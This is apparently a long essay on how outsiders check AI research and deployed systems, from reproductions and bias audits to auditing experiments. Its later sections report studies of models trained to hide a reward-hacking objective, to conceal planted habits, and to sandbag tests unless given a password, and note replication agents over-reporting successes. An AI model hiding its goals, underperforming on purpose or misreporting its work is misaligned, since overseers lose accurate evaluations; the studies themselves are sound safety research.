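OpenAI released the weights of its image-and-text model CLIP in 2021, but not the 400 million pairs of images and captions used to train it. LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, collected public replacements from the web, and another group of researchers wrote a public training program called OpenCLIP. A publicly funded German supercomputer and the start-up Stability AI provided much of the computing.

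At small scale, the rebuild closely matched the original. One of the smaller OpenCLIP models and its OpenAI counterpart both classify about 63% of ImageNet's images correctly without having trained on ImageNet. The researchers then trained models on more data than the original used, up to two billion image-text pairs. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports that OpenAI's models and the OpenCLIP models improve with scale in different ways, although the network designs are identical and the training methods similar. The researchers attribute this difference to the training data. Their inference is reasonable, but testing it directly would require training the same network on OpenAI's pairs, which only OpenAI can do.

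Public data also let researchers check for harmful content, as well as accuracy. LAION-5B, the group's largest collection, lists the addresses and captions of more than five billion images but does not contain the images themselves. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the addresses led to images of child sexual abuse.

LAION had already used software to estimate how likely each image was to be unsafe. Thiel sent the web addresses of high-scoring images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view or keep the pictures. The search found more than 3,000 suspected images, and child protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The real number was probably higher, because many of the links had stopped working and fingerprint matching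 mostly finds images that the authorities already know about.

LAION withdrew the index and published a cleaned version the following August, with about 2,200 suspect links removed. The finding mattered beyond LAION because the image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained on part of the collection.

Thiel needed LAION's list of image addresses, but he did not need to train a model or get anyone's permission. Companies that train image models on private collections also take pictures from the web, but outsiders cannot run the same search to find out whether those collections are cleaner or worse than LAION's. Openness also had drawbacks, since a public index could lead offenders to the images, and LAION took the blame for a problem that a more secretive organisation could have kept quiet.

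### Olmo and the open language models

For language models, the closest equivalent is the Olmo series (originally OLMo) from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. The Olmo models are of the same general kind as commercial ones but do not copy any one product, and the institute publishes everything that went into them.

The third generation came out in late 2025. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the release includes every stage of training, every saved intermediate version and all the data. Its best model has 32 billion parameters and works through problems step by step before answering. On the institute's own set of reasoning tests, it narrows but does not close the gap with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

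The Olmo model trained on six times fewer tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, so the Olmo figure is about six trillion:

6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about twice Chinchilla's training compute and less than a four-hundredth of Grok 4's. A well-funded non-profit can therefore now use more compute than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, though far less than the largest commercial runs use. It can also train a model that comes fairly close to a good open-weight model of the same size.

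Olmo is more useful for checking research than this comparison suggests. Researchers can search its training data for test questions, trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to text it may have learned from, or go through its intermediate versions to see when an ability appeared. The institute names two other fully open projects, Marin and Apertus. Swiss universities built Apertus with a public supercomputing centre.

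Findings from fully open models such as Olmo may not apply to commercial models. If an Olmo model learns a bad behaviour from a certain kind of text, Claude or GPT might learn it the same way, or their developers might have filtered that text out. Studying a fully open model can suggest what to look for in a closed one, but someone still has to check the closed model itself.

### Refitting the Chinchilla curve

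Some checks of industrial research need no training at all. DeepMind's researchers had built Chinchilla to test an answer to a practical question: with a fixed amount of compute, how much should go into a bigger model and how much into more text? They trained over 400 models and worked out the answer in three ways. Two of these gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The third was to fit a formula to the results of the training runs:

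*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

For a model of Chinchilla's size, DeepMind's constants give about 66 tokens per parameter, over three times the ratio from the other two methods.

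Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated this in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), using little more than DeepMind's paper. DeepMind had not published the results of its runs as numbers, but had plotted many of them in a figure, with colour showing the loss. The team converted the figure into a file listing each point's position and colour, then used these to work out model sizes, compute and losses. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 points.

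| | DeepMind's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit removes the conflict between the three methods. The original paper was also suspiciously precise. DeepMind reported that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455, a range about 50 times narrower than the refit's. Such ranges shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching DeepMind's precision would take about 600,000 training runs (50² times the refit's 240), and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

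The original researchers confirmed the cause after Besiroglu and colleagues published a first version. The original researchers had averaged the formula's errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best answer. The same mistake explains the narrow range, because the program barely moved from its starting point each time they reran it to measure the uncertainty.

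A second, smaller problem was that the paper rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the last term of the formula by about 13% for a typical run. The researchers had left the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file.

Outsiders found an error in DeepMind's influential Chinchilla paper, and its authors agreed. The error had made one of the paper's three methods disagree with the main result, but that result held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed DeepMind's advice again. It also describes how two other groups worked out why OpenAI had given different advice in 2020. One reason was that OpenAI had left some parameters out of its count.

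Recovering the points took some luck as well as skill, because it would have been much harder if DeepMind had saved the figure as an ordinary picture. The same method would not work on OpenAI's graph for GPT-4, which does not show the real amounts of compute.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

A disagreement about chip design has gone on for much longer. Engineers designing a chip have to decide where to put its large components, such as blocks of memory. A poor layout makes the chip slower or increases its power use. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) described a Google system that learns to place these components by trial and error. Practising on some chips was supposed to help it produce good layouts for new ones quickly. In 2021, *Nature* published a version of the work claiming that the system took under six hours to produce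 layouts that matched or beat those of human experts.

Google used its own chip designs, which it could not easily share. It later published code for the method, but parts of it came as a compiled program that outsiders could run but not read. A group at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip design researchers Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, wrote open versions of those parts and created public test cases. In 2023 they reported that Google's code generally did no better than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually tightens the rule for keeping them. A commercial design tool tended to do better than Google's code.

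In late 2024 Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied that the critics had not tested the published method. They said the San Diego group had trained the system from scratch for each chip, without the earlier practice that Google calls pre-training. They said the group had also used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, stopped training too early, and run its tests on outdated chips.

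The point about pre-training is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main selling point of Mirhoseini and colleagues' original paper. But Google had not released a pre-trained model when the critics ran their first tests, and its own notes on the code had said that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on one test chip. The dispute is an unusually clear case of the experimenter's regress, in which it is hard to tell whether a failed replication counts against the original result or the replication itself.

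In 2024 Google released a pre-trained model and named the system AlphaChip. The San Diego group then expanded their study. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) covers AlphaChip both trained from scratch and trained further from Google's model. The group also used a stronger version of simulated annealing, added more modern test chips, and measured the speed, power and area of the finished layouts with a commercial tool. They still list Google's pre-training method and its performance on larger problems among the claims that nobody outside Google has confirmed.

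*Nature* added a warning to the paper in 2023 while it looked into the complaints. It removed the warning in 2024, when Google published an addendum, and did not retract the paper. Google says it has used the system to design several generations of its own AI chips. This is some evidence that the system works, although a company might also use a method that is only about as good as the alternatives. Outsiders have good grounds to doubt that the public version beats older methods, but they cannot say much about the version inside Google because its practice chips are still private.

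The Chinchilla dispute ended quickly because both sides had the same data points and could agree on what a good fit was. The two sides in the chip dispute have never used the same experimental setup. If they had agreed beforehand on the test chips, the computing budget and the pre-trained model, they might have avoided several years of argument.

### AI agents as replicators

AI agents can now do much of the work in such checks, such as installing software, writing missing code, running experiments and comparing the results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, they chose one result and a margin of error in advance, gave four agents one attempt each to reproduce the result, and had a separate AI model grade the logs. Human graders mostly agreed with the model's grades.

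| What the paper's authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The agents reproduced a result in 73 of 400 attempts, at a cost of $66 per success, which is cheap compared with a researcher's time even counting the failures. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, so the agents did not fail for lack of computing power. Their most common error was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

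Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Interpreting the failures is a harder problem. In 76 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so the agent may have made a mistake, the paper may be wrong, or the difference may be due to chance. The agents' own reports are unreliable. One agent reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only ten.

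A much larger exercise, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), ran for 19 days in July and August 2026. Anyone could choose a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, have a coding agent try to reproduce it, and publish a log for an automated judge to check. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part and covered 2,226 papers. The judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 papers. In 23%, at least one claim was found to be false or contested.

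People chose which papers to check, so these percentages don't measure how reliable the conference is. The confirmed errors include a faulty theorem and a case where the code optimised something different from what the paper described. Several authors accepted the findings and began corrections. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were themselves wrong. An agent can produce an accusation in an afternoon, but a person may need much longer to check whether it is right.

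Agents can also check papers without rerunning them. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had released code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these discrepancies and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones are counted. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight of the 100 papers. Much ordinary AI research is therefore hard to reproduce, even when the researchers work at universities and mean to share everything.

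None of this evidence covers the largest industrial systems. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded any result that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, which is $192 of computing at their rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 2.6 million times as much. The agents also did worse as the experiments grew and succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at the largest size.

Limited access to commercial models restricts even small experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues dropped 15 of 200 candidate papers because reproducing them required a paid or closed API. Hugging Face (2026) told participants that the real cost of reproducing some papers, especially those on agents, is access to companies' models or search services. Paying will not help if the company has since withdrawn the version used in the paper.

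An agent could probably have done the Chinchilla refit, which needed only a published plot and some painstaking programming. In the chip dispute, it could have written the missing code and run far more comparisons than the San Diego group did. However little it cost to run, it could not have supplied the chip designs Google used for training or OpenAI's 400 million captioned images.

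## Tests of deployed systems by outsiders

Several counterexamples refute the third step of the four-step argument, that people who cannot repeat a company's work cannot find its flaws. In the best-known cases, researchers used a commercial system much as a customer would, gave it material for which they knew the right answers, and counted its mistakes. They did not need the training data or a comparable system of their own.

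### Face analysis at three companies

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all offered software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

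The products were right about 88 to 94% of the faces, which might have satisfied a customer who saw only that figure. The error rates for each group were:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but well over half of each product's errors. Tests on the existing public collections could easily have missed this, because 80% and 86% of the people in the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined had lighter skin.

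The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the results, so the researchers looked at South Africa separately. The portraits there were of good quality, and members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The researchers could not determine the cause because none of the companies said what data it had used for training. Darker skin might have caused the errors directly, or it might have been correlated with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

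One of the two researchers, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so she was not a complete outsider to one of the three companies tested. But the test required only the access that any developer could get.

### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before releasing them publicly, and all three then released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM.

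The follow-up study also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. These two companies can't serve as a control group to show that public naming caused the improvement elsewhere, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have improved too. Better evidence for the effect of naming is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

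On its own copy of the test, IBM found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, much lower than Raji and Buolamwini had reported, but it counted only answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence. Both figures could be correct, since a customer who used every answer would get an error rate closer to 17%, while one who threw out the doubtful answers would get fewer errors but also fewer answers. Microsoft and IBM had a similar disagreement over human parity in speech recognition, where nobody had settled in advance how to measure the human transcribers.

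The improvement may also have been narrow. Outsiders got three companies to fix one flaw, but similar flaws were still widespread in the industry. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

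### Speech recognisers and Black speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparable test of recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Linguists had already recorded and transcribed long interviews with Black speakers in three eastern American communities and white speakers in two Californian ones. The researchers took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and by clip length.

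The average word error rate was 35% for the 73 Black speakers and 19% for the 42 white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which might be considered useless, made up 23% of those for Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of those for white speakers' clips.

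The researchers' tests also pointed to the recognisers' acoustic models, which interpret sounds, as the main source of the gap, rather than their language models, which predict likely words. The commercial language models were private, so the researchers used public ones, including GPT-2, as stand-ins. The Black speakers' words were slightly easier for these models to predict, so word choice could not explain the gap. The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had said word for word. The recognisers still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers.

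This suggests that the problem lay in the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data, but they could not check this without access to the companies' data. Region was another possible explanation, because all the white speakers lived in California. However, the systems made more errors on speakers who used more features of African American English, which suggests that region was not the main reason.

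In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues have since tested four commercial speech recognisers on African American, white, Chicanx and Yakama speakers from a collection of Pacific Northwest English. Using speakers from one region reduces the problem. They also link the errors to particular features of pronunciation.

### Sentences nobody said

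A low average error rate can hide rare but serious mistakes. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) searched transcripts from OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, for passages that nobody had spoken. They used recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. The recordings were licensed for research only, so OpenAI had probably not trained on them.

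The researchers sent 13,140 clips, most about a sentence long, through OpenAI's paid service in April and May 2023. They had noticed that the invented text in Whisper's transcripts often changed from one run to the next, while the words people had really said mostly stayed the same. So they hand-checked the clips where the two transcripts differed and at least one was longer than the human transcript. This method misses any invented text that was the same in both transcripts, so their count is probably too low.

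The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Whisper typically transcribed the real words well, then added words nobody had said. One person's retelling of Cinderella ended with "Thank you for watching!", and a remark about a boy taking an umbrella turned into a story about killing people. The researchers judged 38% of the faulty transcripts harmful because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or false claims to authority such as invented web addresses. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), perhaps because their speech contained longer pauses.

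When the researchers ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance might explain some of the improvement, since the invented text varies between runs, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it. The two original runs had produced 312 faulty transcripts from these clips, so 125 clips had failed both times. The researchers thought the likely reason for the improvement was OpenAI's update to Whisper in late November.

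Koenecke and colleagues also sent the same 187 clips to recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and none of the recognisers produced comparable made-up text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time, but their evidence did not support so strong a conclusion. They had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. Even if the clips had been a random sample, zero failures in 187 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/187, or 1.6%, which is higher than the 1.4% they had found for Whisper.

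Later tests suggest that other companies' speech recognisers have similar problems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them, Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25 to 29% of files that contained only noise. The researchers were presenting their own recogniser, which did so for 4.5%. They may have adapted the other three before testing them, so the figures may not apply to the versions customers use.

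Whisper also still hallucinates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Such recordings are a much harsher test than ordinary interviews, so this result does not contradict the 1.4% figure.

Outsiders can also try to repair Whisper, because OpenAI published its weights. Aparin, Popov and colleagues did so in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found features that distinguished invented text from real transcripts. Changing these features while Whisper large-v3 was running reduced its rate of invented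 text on their non-speech recordings from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. A customer with only API access could have found the flaw but could not have tried this repair.

### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Outsiders can also check how companies obtain their scores. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots that began as an academic project in 2023, lets anyone type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a model's chance of winning depends only on how far apart the two scores are. On the usual scale, model A beats model B with probability

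1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

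Choosing the best of several scores is misleading even if the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average, by luck. Real private versions differ, so a company can gain more by finding the one that voters like best.

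The private tests also gave companies more of the site's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A company's high Arena score might therefore come partly from learning what Arena users ask.

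The lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They began the study because they thought the site was showing Cohere's models to too few users, so they had an interest in the result. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other universities also took part, and much of the evidence comes from public data. But Cohere's position helped with the experiment on identical copies, which required permission to submit private versions. The researchers believe their questions in 2024 partly prompted the site to publish its testing policy that December.

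### What one failure proves

These cases refute the third step as a general claim, because outsiders found serious flaws in systems they could not have rebuilt. Some companies fixed the flaws. But in all the successful studies, the mistakes were fairly common and the right answer was easy to establish, because a person could listen to a recording or look up a member of parliament.

A single confirmed failure can disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company says its speech recogniser never invents text, one transcript that adds thanks to the viewers after a clip of Cinderella shows the claim is false, at least for that version. Claims about fairness need more evidence. One misclassified woman does not show that a product works worse for darker-skinned women, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru needed hundreds of faces.

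No number of clean outputs can prove that a flaw is absent. By the same 3/*n* rule that applied to sabotage tests, the number of random attempts a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is about three divided by the failure rate. At Whisper's rate of 1.4%, that is 214 clips, which a student could check in a few days. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would take about three million attempts, and somebody would have to recognise it among them. A company with many millions of users could see such a failure every day, while academics might never encounter it.

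Testers can do better than random sampling if they have a good idea of where to look. Koenecke and colleagues found that inventions were more common in clips with longer pauses, so a later tester could concentrate on those clips. However, a clean result from a targeted search is even harder to interpret than one from a random sample, because it may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong place. This problem is severe for outsiders who test for sabotage, because they may not know which situations would lead a model to commit it.

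### Systems that change or disappear

A company can change its system the day after an outsider tests it. The change helps users if it fixes the flaw, but it can make the original result impossible to reproduce. Nobody can now run the 187 clips through the April 2023 version of OpenAI's service. IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020 and closed its service, so nobody can rerun the IBM part of Gender Shades.

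Leaderboards have the same problem. Chatbot Arena had officially retired 47 of its 243 public models, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost entirely stopped showing 205 to users. Most of the models it dropped without notice were open-weight or fully open. These models can keep old scores earned against weaker opponents. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available through the developer's API, so a high score may belong to a model that customers cannot use.

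Researchers can reduce these problems by saving the outputs. Koenecke and colleagues published their transcripts and labels, so anyone can still check whether a given sentence was invented. But researchers cannot use saved outputs to answer new questions, such as whether a different setting would have prevented the failure. Published weights avoid most of these problems.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

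Gender Shades used the companies' products in the ordinary way, but researchers studying dangerous behaviour often cannot. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which may look exactly like misuse to the company. The company can close the researcher's account for breaking its terms of service. In the United States, auditors may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers.

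In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model. Longpre and Kapoor also worked on the leaderboard study.

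Companies have adopted parts of the safe harbour proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Meta and Anthropic also had safe harbour policies in 2024, but they reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws for other companies, published a standard legal promise for AI research that its clients can adopt.

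These promises are voluntary, and protection from lawsuits is easier to get than protection from suspension. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a criminal could claim to be doing research. Vetting by universities would address much of that concern, but it would leave out independent researchers and journalists.

### Tests of old models

Academics can also be late to test new models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, screened 112,303 records of papers from 2022 to early 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law, education and coding. They compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers probably ran their tests.

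They did this with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale is fixed so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available, and this gap grew by 4.07 points a year. In papers from the first months of 2026, the most common models were GPT-4o and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was already about three years old. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the gap with companies' internal models was probably larger.

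The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not report when their tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if they took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the gap was 3.52 points.

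The smaller figure doesn't depend on a guess about dates, but it may not be typical, because researchers who report the date may also take more care to choose a recent model, and medical papers report it far more often than coding papers do. So the typical academic test uses a model that is behind the best one available, but the gap may be much less than a full generation. It is more certain that the gap has grown, because the researchers found growth under every assumption about dates that they tried.

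The gap may exist because peer review takes time, the best models cost more, or some researchers lack access to them, but the study cannot separate these explanations. It found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used models that were further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions.

The lag would do less harm if the papers made clear what they had tested. The researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models studied. Some models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering. Only about a fifth of the full texts on these models report whether the mode was on.

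One confirmed success shows that an AI model can do a task, but many failures may only show that the testers used a weak model or a poor prompt. Researchers who test GPT-4 and write "AI fails at diagnosis" in their abstract are therefore claiming much more than their evidence supports. In safety evaluation, an old model's failure at a harmful task could falsely reassure people about a new model that nobody outside the company has tested.

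## Experiments on how much access a checker needs

Outsiders who test a system through its public interface may miss a failure that is rare or that the model has learned to hide. Several groups have measured how much difference deeper access makes, mostly by planting a problem in a model, giving checkers different tools and seeing who finds it.

### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't check a model rigorously if they see only its outputs, and these experiments test that claim. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so these auditors have to guess which inputs matter. They also can't tell the model's behavior apart from that of the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from a filter,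 and the model alone might have answered.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes inside the model would alter its output, and use this to search for inputs that make it fail. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations and look for bias, while one who can read the model's internal activity can check whether it contains information about the user's politics. If classifiers find none, the model is probably not pandering in this way. A better classifier might still find something, but the result is evidence that a flaw is absent, which is hard to get by testing outputs.

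They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the company's own test results. David Thiel's search of LAION-5B relied on this kind of access.

The blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) by mathbabe, whose company does black-box audits, dismisses Casper's paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Several of Casper's co-authors also have a stake in the question, because they work at Apollo Research, which evaluates companies' models and would benefit from deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has the advantage of showing how the system would behave in practice.

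Outsiders can also use white-box methods indirectly, by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a game to test how useful access is to a checker. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, getting a high score in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model.

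Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team with only API access failed, while the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. Casper and colleagues would predict this result, but it is weak evidence. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team.

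The human game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. A follow-up with AI agents, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), suggests that both mattered, since tools for reading the model's internal activity and a search engine for its training data were key to winning. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so in 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

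### When black-box tools did better

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to admit to these habits. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

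An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied pieces of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Without the second model, this kind of tool was no better than chatting. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on those with the stronger secrecy training.

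This counts against Casper and colleagues' position, but less than it may seem. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes had the right evidence but failed to interpret it, so a stronger agent or a human expert might learn more from the same internal readings. The agent also couldn't search the training data, which had been very useful in Marks's game. And the best tool requires access that an ordinary chat window doesn't provide, although a company could provide it without revealing any weights.

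No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned their habits from example conversations and then received the stronger secrecy training. The best tool beat ordinary chat by about two percentage points on these models.

### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do, which could lead a safety evaluation to pass a dangerous model. One team trained five models. Two of them did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the checkers.

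Three or four checkers then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read the models' internal activity but not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly, which is probably worse than they would have done by guessing at random. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models.

The checkers then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from the same test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, so the checkers caught the one they had missed. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the checkers' score rose only to two out of five.

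Permission to train may still be more useful for safety evaluation than that score suggests. Someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon needs to see its best performance, but doesn't need to know whether it was holding back before. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers for that reason. They warn that password-protected models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals, and that one team of checkers is too few for reliable statistics.

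### Trading access for data and computing power

Access is only one of the things an auditor needs, and an auditor with little access might make up for it with more queries or computing power. Goyal and colleagues varied all three together to find out when this works.

The researchers replaced the human auditor with a small neural network called a probe. They trained it on examples with known answers, then scored it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added how confident the model was, and further levels added layers of the model's internal activity, working back from the output towards the input. The size of the probe represented the auditor's computing power.

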